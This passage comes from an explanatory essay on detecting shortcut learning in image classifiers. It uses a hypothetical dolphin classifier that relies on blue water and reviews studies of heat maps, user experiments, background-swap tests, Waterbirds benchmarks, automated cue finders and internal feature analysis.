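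This is good evidence that explanations, including black-box ones, can help people discover a shortcut. But the classifier had got half the photos that participants studied wrong, whereas the mixed classifier gets only 1 photo in 100 wrong. None of the six methods helped in a harder case, in which a standard network often confused kit foxes with red foxes, even though half the examples were again mistakes. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* considers one possible explanation, which is that a heat map shows where the model's evidence is but not what about that region matters.

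This is less of a problem with text, because a highlighted word is itself the feature. Ribeiro and colleagues asked people with no background in machine learning to read explanations of the newsgroup classifier and mark words it shouldn't use. Three rounds of marking and retraining took just under 11 minutes of a person's time in total, and the classifier then did much better on web pages that the participants didn't know existed. However, the participants knew to look for bad features, whereas an investigator about to approve a model may not be looking for them.

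### Planted tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied the case where the person reading an explanation doesn't know what to look for. Their example is an engineer who receives a model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag in the images.

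They planted three signals in training images: a tag, a pattern of vertical stripes and a blurred background. Each signal appeared in only one class. The models had to judge bone age from X-rays of hands, grade arthritis from X-rays of knees, or name a dog's breed. In the bone-age task, for example, the tag went on the X-rays of children in the pre-puberty category.

To check whether a model had learned the shortcut, the researchers took images that lacked the signal and that the model had not put in the class paired with that signal in training. They then added the signal and measured the share of images that the model switched to that class, called the *spurious score*. They classed a model as faulty if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its scores were below 0.1 for every signal and class.

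The faulty models are trained networks that work similarly to the mixed classifier. The tag nearly always determines the answer when it is present, but without it the model has to use the bones to choose between the other four age categories. Networks can therefore learn context-dependent shortcuts when these help on the training data, as premise 2 of the dolphin argument requires, although here the researchers arranged the data.

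Computing the spurious score requires only the model's inputs and outputs. If the signal is a blue background, the mixed classifier would score 1 and the shape-only classifier would score 0. An investigator who suspects a particular signal can run this test without any explanation tool, so explanations are most valuable for revealing signals that nobody suspects.

Adebayo and colleagues measured this by comparing heat maps from faulty and normal models. Their measure of visual similarity is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. They describe values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. They made four comparisons:

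- **Known signal:** the faulty model's map of a tagged image, against an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A high value is good.
- **Unknown signal:** the faulty model's map of an untagged image, against the normal model's map of it. A high value is bad, because nothing in the map would alert the reader.
- **False alarm:** the normal model's map of a tagged image, against the faulty model's map of it. A high value is bad.
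- **False alarm, ideal map:** the normal model's map of a tagged image, against the ideal map of the tag. A high value is again bad.

The results for the tag are below. Each cell gives the values for bone age / knees / dogs.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65 / 0.51 / 0.71 | 0.66 / 0.49 / 0.76 | 0.67 / 0.47 / 0.79 | 0.81 / 0.76 / 0.88 |
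| Unknown signal | 0.37 / 0.32 / 0.42 | 0.39 / 0.33 / 0.41 | 0.35 / 0.35 / 0.39 | 0.75 / 0.66 / 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51 / 0.46 / 0.59 | 0.55 / 0.47 / 0.64 | 0.53 / 0.45 / 0.68 | 0.68 / 0.69 / 0.73 |
| False alarm, ideal map | 0.56 / 0.42 / 0.76 | 0.53 / 0.48 / 0.73 | 0.46 / 0.41 / 0.77 | 0.61 / 0.63 / 0.81 |

(SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image.)

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the second row that the methods don't reveal an unknown tag. That is a natural reading for guided backpropagation. But for the other three methods, the similarity values run from 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak or just above weak on the paper's own scale, so the faulty and normal models produced rather different maps even for images without the tag.

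That doesn't show that anyone would notice the shortcut from the maps, because an engineer with one model has no normal model to compare it with. Maps from two normal models might also differ this much, and none of the four comparisons tests that. The second row therefore doesn't show whether these three methods would alert an engineer to an unknown shortcut.

The false alarms are more convincing. On dog photos with the tag, the plain gradient's maps resembled the ideal map slightly more for the normal model (0.76) than for the model that relied on the tag (0.71). A reader who saw the tag highlighted would have learned almost nothing about whether the model relied on it. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that attributions follow whatever stands out visually, whether or not it is informative, and warns that conspicuous artificial features can make explanation methods look better than they are.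 A tag is conspicuous, so it could have inflated the known-signal figures as well.

Blur was much harder to find. Even when the researchers knew about it, the maps' similarity to the ideal map was only 0.13 to 0.35. *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency*, a 2022 interactive article from Google PAIR, describes a similar problem in models that tell cats from dogs. One model relies on the animal's colour, but its maps highlight the face and body, as a good model's would. A dolphin classifier's reliance on blue water should be easier to notice, because the water is in a different part of the photo from the dolphin.

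Google PAIR also trained a model on data in which half the cat photos had a watermark. The model classified many cats in photos without a watermark as dogs, but very few of the maps for those photos highlighted the corner where the watermark would have been. A black-box tool that covers parts of a photo with boxes revealed a shortcut that depended on the watermark when the boxes were large, but not when they were smaller, because each smaller box left most of the watermark in view.

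Adebayo and colleagues tested two other kinds of explanation. The first, TCAV, measures how strongly a class depends on a concept, such as "wrist", that the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them specifically, but missed the blur. When they tested only the medical concepts a radiologist would think of, they couldn't distinguish the faulty model's scores from the normal model's. The second kind ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. It works if someone starts from a tagged image and notices that the top-ranked training images have tags too.

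The experiments also included a version of TCAV that finds its own concepts by cutting images into segments. The segmentation isolated the tag in only a quarter of the examples and didn't work for stripes or blur.

These methods all use gradients, internal activations or both, so they are white-box tools. The experiments didn't include occlusion, LIME or Shapley values. Occlusion should wrongly flag the tag less often, because covering something a model ignores has little effect on its output. It would still fail to reveal a model's reliance on the tag in any image without one, unless whatever replaced the covered area happened to contain a tag.

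### What people did with the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. They rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told one group about possible spurious signals and left the other uninformed. These were the median ratings:

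| What participants saw | Normal model, uninformed | Faulty model, uninformed | Normal model, informed | Faulty model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among uninformed participants, every kind of explanation lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3. The normal model's median stayed at 4 with SmoothGrad and TCAV, so these explanations helped people tell the two models apart. Influential training images lowered both models' medians equally. But 3 is the middle of the scale, which isn't clear enough for an investigator who has to approve or reject a model. The only median below 3 came from people who saw TCAV scores and knew what kind of fault to look for.

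The paper's conclusion rests more on these ratings than on the unknown-signal measure, but the ratings test only indirectly whether people found the shortcut. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) report that people in pilot studies for a different experiment would call a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. Some of Adebayo and colleagues' participants may have noticed the signal and not minded.

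Sixt and colleagues therefore asked people directly which features mattered to a model. They invented two animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in the position of their legs. When an animal's legs were ambiguous, its colour gave extra information, because Stretchies were more likely to be red and Peekies blue. As the legs became clearer, colour gradually stopped being informative. This is close to a context-dependent shortcut, and the trained model learned to use colour. Changing only the colour flipped 7% of its answers, compared with 42% for changing the legs.

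The simplest explanation was a grid of 50 images, sorted by how confident the model was in each answer. It used nothing but inputs and outputs. Another group saw counterfactuals, in this case rows of images in which an animal gradually changed until the model changed its answer. These came from the model's own internals, as did the highlighted concepts that a third group saw. After exclusions, 192 participants judged whether each of five features was relevant:

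| Explanation | All five features | Colour (relevant) | Background (irrelevant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid of outputs | 80.8% | 59.2% | 95.8% |
| Counterfactuals | 84.5% | 82.3% | 79.0% |
| Concepts | 32.2% | 32.2% | 18.6% |

Guessing would give 50%, so people with the grid barely noticed the colour. In the *Two4Two* (2021) pilot, which had 30 people and also used a simple display of examples, 43% found it. Counterfactuals helped a lot with colour, but they also changed the background very slightly, and some participants took this as a sign that the background mattered. Overall, the difference between counterfactuals and the grid was not statistically significant. Both more elaborate methods used the model's internals, and one did far worse than the grid, so access to the internals alone didn't determine how much people learned.

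The participants' written answers help explain why the colour bias was hard to find. Many expected a relevant feature to fit every image. One reasoned that colour couldn't matter because there were blue animals of both kinds. Most people who reasoned this way missed the bias. Someone who saw the mixed classifier recognise a dolphin on sand could easily dismiss blue water on the same grounds.

Even this experiment was easier than a real investigation, because the questions named each feature. Participants had to judge whether colour was relevant, but they didn't have to think of colour themselves.

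### Information that readers may not see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) disputed the pessimistic conclusion in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They first tested Adebayo and colleagues' measures on two sets of made-up heat maps. The ideal set highlighted exactly what each model used, and the other was pure noise. The unknown-signal measure was 0.991 for the ideal maps and 0.996 for the noise, so it could hardly distinguish a perfect tool from a useless one.

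Their alternative replaces the human reader with a second classifier, which predicts from an explanation whether the model behind it is faulty. For each of three signals (a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole image), they trained 200 networks to recognise simple computer-generated shapes, 100 with the signal as a shortcut and 100 without it. They then trained the second classifier on explanations of 70 networks of each kind and tested it on explanations of the remaining 30 of each. Its accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, and 50% means that it did no better than guessing.

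These results are for heat maps made with Integrated Gradients on two image collections, dSprites and 3dshapes. "Unrelated images" don't contain the signal and don't belong to the class that had it in training. They are the closest equivalent to photos that give a human reader no clue.

| Signal | dSprites, all images | dSprites, unrelated images | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, unrelated images |
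|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 79.9% | 59.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Stripe | 83.1% | 68.9% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Noise | 71.7% | 61.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |

Two other kinds of explanation, influential training images and extracted concepts, gave overall scores between 57% and 89%. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that explanations often contain substantial information about a shortcut that people can't perceive. In the 3dshapes experiment, the heat maps of unrelated images look ordinary to a person, yet they could almost always be used to identify the faulty networks. The paper reports no test with human readers, though, so "can't perceive" is the researchers' own judgement.

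A bigger limitation is that the second classifier had been trained on explanations from 70 networks with the same fault. To use this method on the dolphin classifier, somebody would have to train dozens of networks that rely on blue water and dozens that don't. Anybody who suspected the water enough to do that could test the dolphin classifier directly by painting a background blue. The experiment doesn't test whether a classifier that had learned to recognise squares and stripes would detect a new kind of shortcut, which is what the investigator would need.

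Tracing a mistake back to the training data may require less advance knowledge of the shortcut. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a model had learned to associate a red patch with sheep, and it mistook a sheep without the patch for a cow. Grad-CAM couldn't reveal the patch because the photo didn't contain one. The training images that most influenced the mistake showed sheep with red patches, and a map of the most influential image highlighted the patch. An investigator could therefore find a shortcut using a photo that lacks it, but would need the training images, the model's gradients and a mistake to start from.

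Shortcuts may also be easier to notice when an explanation uses words rather than highlighted regions. The concepts that Bolaños and colleagues found for their applause detector include laughter, and a reader can see that it doesn't belong there without having suspected it beforehand.

### Recent user studies

Several user studies from 2025 and 2026 did not test whether people could find a shortcut unprompted. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether heat maps gave them enough information and made them trust the model's answer. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that adding text written by a language model to visual explanations increased people's trust in the AI and their sense of understanding it. Neither result shows that people became better at recognising a bad model. An explanation that increases trust in both good and bad models would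 make the dolphin investigator's mistake more likely.

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) asked people to find unwanted features, but first explained what a shortcut is, using wolves and snow as the example. It then asked them to mark concepts that didn't focus on the right object or seemed irrelevant. This is a sensible way to clean up a model, but the participants resemble Adebayo and colleagues' informed group. *DEXTER* (2025), which explains image classifiers with generated pictures and text, asked 100 people whether its pictures matched what the classifier attended to. This tests whether an explanation is accurate more than whether a reader would act on it.

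### Seals, ice and whales

In *On Thin Ice*, Zhou, Aghakishiyeva and colleagues (2025) applied explanation tools to a model much closer to the dolphin example. They trained a detector on 1,974 drone images of harbour seals in Glacier Bay National Park, then used LIME and two gradient-based methods to examine whether it recognised the seals or the ice and rock around them.

LIME's highest-scoring point fell inside the box around the seal for 122 of 132 seals, although only about half of the area LIME highlighted was inside the box. Masking the seals made the detector miss them 97% of the time, which is good evidence that icy surroundings alone weren't enough for a detection in these images. The detector also mistook patches of black ice for seals, and all three methods highlighted that ice. In these cases the detector confused two things that look alike, which is different from relying on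 the background. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding more examples of black ice to the training data.

*Explainable AI for Biodiversity Monitoring and Ecological Image Analysis* (Bent, Houliston and colleagues, 2026) extended this work by using a generative model to replace seals in the images with ice or a boat. In one example the detection disappeared when ice replaced the seals, but in another the detector identified the boat as a seal.

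Bent and colleagues also trained a model to outline the bodies and fins of minke, blue and humpback whales. In one image, LIME gave the most weight to the two whales and some to the disturbed water around one of them. They took this to mean that the model used the water's texture as well as the whale's shape, and noted that it might depend on context. Here a black-box tool produced the kind of clue that the dolphin investigator would hope for. To confirm it, somebody would have to smooth the water in the image and see whether the model's outline changed.

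The researchers were also well placed to interpret the clue, because they knew that wakes, ice and boats often confuse such models and could see from the labels which detections were wrong. Nobody had planted a shortcut, so there is no way to tell what the explanations missed. Bent and colleagues call for studies of whether explanations help ecologists find errors and biases in a model. All the seal images came from a single site, so these explanations could not have shown whether the detector would follow a different rule on, say, a sandy beach.

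## Testing the model on photos chosen to separate animal from background

The researchers who studied the seal detector had no photos of sandy beaches, but they could have made some. An investigator can likewise make a test photo for the dolphin classifier by painting blue water over the dolphin in a photo taken at sea. The mixed classifier still outputs "dolphin" for this photo and the shape-only classifier doesn't, so one picture is enough to tell them apart. This is the best black-box reply to the dolphin argument, because premise 3 assumes that the investigator can use only the photos they happen to find.

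The dolphin has to go, because turning only the sand behind a stranded dolphin blue changes neither classifier's answer.

An explanation tool estimates how much each part of the input contributed to an answer the model has given, whereas in a behavioural test the investigator starts with a claim, such as "this model never answers 'dolphin' unless a dolphin is in the photo", and looks for a photo that disproves it. The test produces no attribution scores to misread, but it doesn't show why the model failed. A model that answers "dolphin" on empty sea might be responding to blue, to waves or to a level horizon, or it might give that answer to everything. The investigator would need more photos to find out, perhaps of a blue wall, a grey sea and a cat on a sofa.

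To measure how much a model depends on backgrounds, the investigator can swap them across a whole test set. Suppose we separate the animal from the background in each of the 1,000 photos and then give each animal a background from another photo. In the "matched" version of the set, the new background comes from a photo with the same label. In the "random" version, it can come from any photo, which breaks the link between blue water and dolphins. These are the accuracies we should expect:

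| Classifier | Matched | Random | Random, dolphin photos only | Random, other photos only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape-only | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mixed (blue or shape) | 99% | 75.5% | 100% | 51% |
| Needs both (blue and shape) | 98% | 74.5% | 49% | 100% |
| Blue alone | 97% | 50% | 49% | 51% |
| Rare-trigger | 99.9% | 99.95% | 100% | 99.9% |

The mixed classifier and the classifier with the opposite fault both lose 23.5 points. The last two columns distinguish them, so accuracy is worth reporting separately for each label. The rare-trigger classifier improves slightly because random swapping puts the trigger colour behind a dolphin half the time, where its answer happens to be right.

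### Swapping backgrounds on ImageNet

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) ran this kind of test on nine broad classes from ImageNet, such as dogs, insects and fish. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photos that researchers use to train and compare image classifiers. The team used a program to cut out the foregrounds and removed the worst cut-outs from the test set by hand.

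ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet, classified 96.2% of the original photos correctly. Its accuracy fell to 82.3% with backgrounds from the same class and 76.3% with backgrounds from random classes. The first 14 points were lost even though the new backgrounds suited the animals, probably because of rough edges and other side effects of pasting. The effect of a misleading background is therefore the 6-point difference between the two kinds of swap, rather than the full 20-point drop from the original photos.

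Accuracy fell by 6 to 14 percentage points from matched to random backgrounds across five networks trained on ImageNet, and by 13 to 22 points across five trained only on photos from the nine classes. Another network, trained on a smaller set of photos from those classes, needed the background to get about 35% of the test photos right. More accurate networks tended to lose less accuracy when backgrounds were swapped, although they were also better at guessing the class from the background alone. Xiao and colleagues could not fully explain why training on the whole of ImageNet helped. When they tested more photos and finer classes separately, neither made much difference.

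### Waterbirds

Achara and colleagues used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues introduced the original version in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). In its training set, 95% of waterbirds and 95% of landbirds appeared on the matching background. Of the 4,795 training photos, about 3,500 showed landbirds on land, 1,060 waterbirds on water and 180 landbirds on water, while only 56 showed waterbirds on land.

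The test set splits each kind of bird equally between the two backgrounds, so that the rare groups have enough photos to measure accuracy. To calculate average accuracy, Sagawa and colleagues weighted each of the four groups by its share of the training data. A ResNet-50 scored 97.3% on average but 60.0% in its worst group. When they stopped training after one pass through the data, the average was only 3.5 points lower, at 93.8%, but accuracy in the worst group was 6.7%.

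The fully trained network got every training photo right, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so getting unusual training photos right doesn't show that a model has learned to ignore the background.

Sagawa and colleagues also trained networks to do as well as possible on whichever group was currently worst. With one pass through the data, this raised worst-group accuracy from 6.7% to 86.0% and lowered average accuracy by less than a percentage point. The method requires group labels for the training photos and at least some photos from every group. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), the same method's worst-group accuracy was 82.2% with the rare groups in the training set and 27.6% without them.

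A group's accuracy is an average, so it can hide poor performance on part of the group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within Waterbirds' rare groups, and most training methods then performed notably worse on their worst group.

### Newer models on the same test

Models that have never trained on Waterbirds still do badly on some groups of its photos. One version of CLIP, a 2021 model that rates how well a picture matches a piece of text, scored 84.4% on average but 45.3% in its worst group in *SegDebias* (2025). Another version averaged 75.3%, with 47.2% in its worst group, in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026).

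In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) tested three openly available multimodal models, which take pictures and text. They defined "waterbird" in the prompt and asked whether the picture showed one.

| Model | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land | Landbird on water | Landbird on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 94.6% | 81.4% | 64.0% | 96.0% |
| Llama | 94.3% | 79.9% | 39.0% | 70.9% |
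| LLaVA | 59.3% | 13.2% | 77.4% | 99.8% |

All three do worse when the background doesn't suit the bird, but their errors differ. Llama errs more like the mixed classifier, because it recognises most waterbirds on either background but also mistakes 61% of landbirds on water for waterbirds. LLaVA is closer to the classifier that needs both features, since it misses 87% of waterbirds on land.

Benchmarks of this sort are rarer for the largest commercial models. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) criticizes evaluations for often giving one overall score, which mixes evidence from the object with evidence from the background. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) tested a related weakness by asking models to compare original pictures with altered ones. GPT-5 correctly answered 65.0% of the questions about whether something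 was present, but only 26.7% of the counting questions. However, *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) found that multimodal language models invent far fewer objects than earlier vision-language models did.

The strongest models can also be inconsistent. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) found in *Humanity's First Exam* that the top five models scored 96% to 98% on single tries at easy questions, but averaged 86% when they had to answer correctly on repeated tries and close variants of each question. So one answer to a pasted photo is weaker evidence about such a model than about the dolphin classifiers, which always give the same answer to the same picture.

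### Tools that look for the shortcut themselves

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) points out that benchmarks like Waterbirds require somebody to know the groups and the suspect feature beforehand. Several kinds of tool try to find suspect features as well as test whether the model relies on them.

The tool creates a counterfactual image by making the smallest meaningful change to a photo that gets a different answer from the model. A person then compares the two pictures. Delzer and Bender explain in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that the change may reveal a shortcut if it affects something that shouldn't matter. They also warn that the qualities of a good counterfactual can conflict. For example, Sixt and colleagues' participants found the colour bias more often with counterfactuals, but tiny changes to the background misled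 some of them.

With the mixed classifier, the starting photo largely determines what a counterfactual reveals. For a photo of empty sea, the smallest change that alters the label is to recolour the water, which reveals that the model relies on background colour. For a photo of a stranded dolphin, the smallest change is to remove the dolphin, which makes the model look sound. A photo of a cat on a beach could be labelled "dolphin" after either turning the background blue or replacing the cat with a dolphin, so a tool that stops at one counterfactual may show only the change of animal.

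Image generators can also cause problems. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) had to reject many generated counterfactuals. Some were ambiguous or of poor quality, but the rejections are also consistent with image generators' tendency to produce familiar scenes. Xiao and colleagues similarly avoided using generative models to fill gaps in photos, because a model filling in part of a flower may have learned to put an insect there.

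Some tools start from the model's mistakes and look for groups of photos with many errors. Some of these convert photos and text into lists of numbers that can be compared, look for clusters of photos with a high error rate, and find words that describe each cluster. Others cluster the failures, write captions for them, and generate more pictures to check the pattern. Hosseini and colleagues note that several of these tools still need people to annotate photos or choose the candidate words.

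For the mixed classifier, all ten mistakes would fall in one group that a caption could describe as "sea". The rare-trigger classifier makes only one mistake in 1,000 photos, too few to form a group. If the collection has no photos of empty sea, the mixed classifier makes no mistakes, so the tool has none to group. A related method, in which people picked out suspect features from inside a network and ranked photos by them, found no shortcuts for nearly two-thirds of ImageNet classes. Hosseini and colleagues take this as a limit of the method, though some of those classes may have had no shortcuts to find.

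**Language models that propose shortcuts.** SpurLens, Hosseini and colleagues' own tool, tests its suggestions on real photos:

1. GPT-4 lists objects and background elements that often appear with the target, such as a road with a fire hydrant.
2. Further questions to GPT-4 filter out unsuitable suggestions.
3. An object detector ranks real photos by how clearly they show each remaining cue.
4. The model under test says whether it sees the target in the photos at the top and bottom of each ranking.
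5. The tool reports the cue with the largest difference between the two.

It does this separately for photos with and without the target. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, a version of Qwen3.5 from 2026 recognised objects in 96.9% of photos that showed the strongest cue and 86.4% of photos that didn't. It reported absent objects in 6.8% of photos with the cue and 0.3% of photos without it. For GPT-4o-mini, recognition fell from 88.0% with the cue to 67.6% without it. These figures probably overstate the typical effect somewhat, because the tool picks the largest of many measured differences for each object, but a comparison with random rankings suggests the effect is real.

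SpurLens is designed to find strong cues reliably rather than to find every cue. One of its filters discards a cue if almost every example of the target has it, and another discards pairs that nearly always occur together, such as trains and railways. Water could easily fail both filters as a cue for dolphins, and the tool would then discard the shortcut that the investigator needs to find.

Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, give a language model more freedom. Their agent, SAIA, looks at the photos that score highest, proposes an attribute that the model might rely on, and generates or edits pictures to test it. It then checks its conclusion by generating new pictures that should score high and others that should score low. If the scores don't separate well enough, it tries again, for up to ten rounds.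 SAIA found that CLIP recognises teachers partly by their classrooms and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians.

Li and colleagues also built models that depend on two attributes. Five required both, such as a bench that is wooden and on a beach, and SAIA identified both attributes in four of them (80%). Another five required only one of the two, as the dolphin classifier does, and SAIA identified both in just one (20%). With only five models in each set, these percentages are rough. Li and colleagues say the agent probably stops once it has found one attribute that works.

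The mixed classifier would be harder still. Even the "either one" models respond strongly only if the picture contains a bench, and the final check uses only pictures that contain the target. The mixed classifier gives the same answer for every picture with a dolphin, whatever the background, so this check could never reveal the blue rule. SAIA would have to find the rule earlier, perhaps because a photo of empty sea was among the highest-scoring images.

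A program can also search for a high-scoring picture by making random changes, keeping those that raise the model's score, and repeating. With access to a network's internals, feature visualisation can follow gradients instead. Xiao and colleagues did a simpler search, keeping each foreground fixed and trying different backgrounds. For 87.5% of foregrounds, they found a background that made the network answer with the background's class. The most effective insect background made it answer "insect" for 52% of the foregrounds that weren't insects.

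A search for the highest "dolphin" score might end at plain blue or at a dolphin, since the mixed classifier gives both the maximum. The investigator can rule out the second result by allowing only pictures without a dolphin. For the rare-trigger classifier, the score stays at 0 until the colour is right, so it can't guide the search toward that colour.

### Confident answers from scattered pixels

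People and language models can propose only shortcuts they can name. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, give some reason to think that networks also use patterns nobody would name. They took tiny photos from CIFAR-10, a ten-class collection, and hid one pixel at a time, always the one whose removal reduced the network's confidence least. They kept the smallest set of pixels that still gave the original answer with at least 99% confidence.

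On average, that set contained less than 5% of the photo's pixels, or about 50. To a person it looks like scattered dots. When Carter and colleagues kept 5% of the pixels in every test photo, the networks were as accurate as on the full photos and slightly more confident. The procedure for CIFAR-10 uses only the model's outputs, but the version for larger ImageNet photos needs gradients.

It isn't clear how much we can learn from this about ordinary photos. One network was 94.8% accurate on pixels chosen for it, but another of the same design was only 25.8% accurate on those pixels, so the procedure may partly be finding quirks of a single network on strange inputs. Carter and colleagues answer that new networks trained only on such pixels do almost as well on the test set, which they take as evidence of real patterns in the data. That is a fair point, but the original network saw the whole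 photo when its predictions determined which pixels to keep. The positions of the pixels could therefore reveal its prediction, and the new networks could learn to use them.

If Carter and colleagues are right, a dolphin classifier could pass every background-swap test without using the dolphin's shape. It might instead rely on a few pixels of skin texture, which stay with the animal when someone pastes it onto a new background.

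### Whether a failure on an artificial photo counts

A model may also fail on a pasted photo because of the pasting itself. Hosseini and colleagues raise this objection to their own Waterbirds results, and so prefer real photos. Another of their experiments shows how large the effect could be. They removed the patches that showed an object before the model processed the picture, then asked whether the object was there. On COCO photos with few misleading cues, Qwen2-VL answered yes 15.1% of the time, compared with 1.8% for ordinary photos without the object. It also answered yes for 5.5% of completely black pictures, which have no background to mislead it.

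A good control removes much of the problem. Xiao and colleagues also pasted foregrounds onto matching backgrounds, so that both sets had rough edges. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* similarly passes the ordinary photos through the same image generator as the altered ones. Such controls can't rule out that artefacts and an unusual background do harm only in combination.

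Whether the failure matters depends on what the global claim covers. If it covers all possible images, a pasted photo that the model gets wrong disproves it, however odd the photo looks. If it covers only photos from survey planes, the investigator has to show that the model also fails on photos like those. This is easy for the mixed classifier, because anybody can photograph empty sea. The 87.5% result is harder to interpret, because many of those combinations of foreground and background would never occur in real photos.

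### Trying every colour

Painting the background blue does not expose the rare-trigger classifier, because its fault appears only if a person or a search procedure tries the right colour. Swapping in random backgrounds from the collection finds that colour no faster than testing random photos.

An investigator who suspects background colour, but no particular colour, can do better by testing colours at regular intervals. A screen colour consists of three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. Suppose the trigger covers at least 16 consecutive values of each. Trying every 16th value of each number gives 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 plain backgrounds, at least one of which must fall within the trigger's range. Running the model on a cat pasted onto each background is therefore certain to find the fault, even if no photo in the collection has that colour.

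This works because three numbers describe a plain background. If the trigger were one colour on the left half of the picture and another on the right, the same method would need about 17 million runs. The method also covers only the kind of trigger that the investigator thought of.

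## Looking inside for the component that responds to blue water

Premise 4 of the dolphin argument is that analysis of a model's internals doesn't depend on which inputs somebody sampled. If this is right, an investigator could find a rule about background colour by examining the classifier's internals, without having thought of the rule first. But most white-box methods begin by running the model on photos, so the premise has to be checked step by step.

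### Finding a feature for blue

Suppose the mixed classifier is a trained network. Its last hidden layer contains a number $h_b$, which is 1 if the background is blue and 0 otherwise, and a number $h_s$, which does the same for a dolphin's shape. The network answers "dolphin" if

$$h_b + h_s > 0.5,$$

so either one is enough. A real layer has hundreds or thousands of numbers, and none of them comes with a label. The investigator runs the network on a collection of photos, records these activations and looks for a *feature*, meaning a pattern in them that corresponds to something a person can name.

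The simplest candidate is a single *neuron*, which is one number in the layer. The investigator looks at the photos for which that number is highest. If they all show open sea, the neuron is probably related to blue water. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) automated this in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*. Their tool passes each neuron's most activating photos to a second model trained on pictures and text, so an investigator can search a network's neurons by typing "blue water". One difficulty is that a neuron may respond to several unrelated things.

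A *probe* learns from labelled photos to predict from the whole layer's activations whether the background is blue, but it can easily learn to detect dolphins instead. In the 1,000 test photos, a probe that used only $h_s$ would be right about the background 97% of the time, because dolphins and blue water nearly always occur together. Another common method takes the average activations on photos with blue backgrounds and subtracts the average on the other photos. Here the difference is 1 for $h_b$ and 480/490 − 20/510 = 0.94 for $h_s$, so the resulting "blue" direction represents dolphins almost as strongly as blue water.

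Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, avoided this problem on Waterbirds by showing a network the same 64 birds on both land and water. Doing the same with dolphins would give a difference of 1 for $h_b$ and 0 for $h_s$. The researchers then trained classifiers not to depend on the direction they had found. Accuracy in the worst group was about 90% when the direction came from a difference of averages and about 80% when it came from a probe trained to detect the background, so the direction that best detects a feature is not always the best one to train against.

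Dreyer, Berend and colleagues point out that even a perfect probe shows only that the network encodes the background. The shape-only classifier might also contain $h_b$ without using it.

A *sparse autoencoder* needs no labels. It is a second network that learns to rewrite the activations *h* for each photo *x* as a sum of a few entries from a long dictionary:

$$h(x) = \sum_i a_i(x)\,v_i + c + \varepsilon(x).$$

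Each $v_i$ is a direction in the layer, and $a_i(x)$ measures how strongly the photo activates it. The constant $c$ is the same for every photo, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the part the dictionary doesn't capture. Training keeps $\varepsilon$ small while leaving almost all the $a_i$ at zero, which tends to produce features that people can recognise. The investigator still has to name each feature from the photos that activate it, but doesn't need to suspect blue in advance.

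### From the feature to the answer

In the toy network, the investigator can read the effect of blue directly from the weights, which give $h_b$ exactly as much influence as $h_s$. In a deeper network, a feature acts through other features in later layers, so researchers trace these connections to find a circuit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that a circuit shows how features interact to produce behaviour, which looking at them one at a time does not.

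How the components interact also matters. If the threshold in the toy network were 1.5 instead of 0.5, the classifier would need both blue water and a dolphin to output "dolphin". The connection from blue to "dolphin" would be just as strong, so an investigator who looked only at connections couldn't distinguish the two classifiers, just as they couldn't using Shapley values. They could distinguish them by also reading the threshold inside the network.

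To confirm the connection, the investigator changes the feature and runs the rest of the network. With $h_b$ set to 0, the classifier no longer labels empty sea as "dolphin". It still labels a dolphin at sea as "dolphin" because the shape is enough, which is also why occlusion missed the shortcut. Switching the feature on is a better test. Setting $h_b$ to 1 for a photo of a cat on a beach changes the label to "dolphin", without the need for a blue photo.

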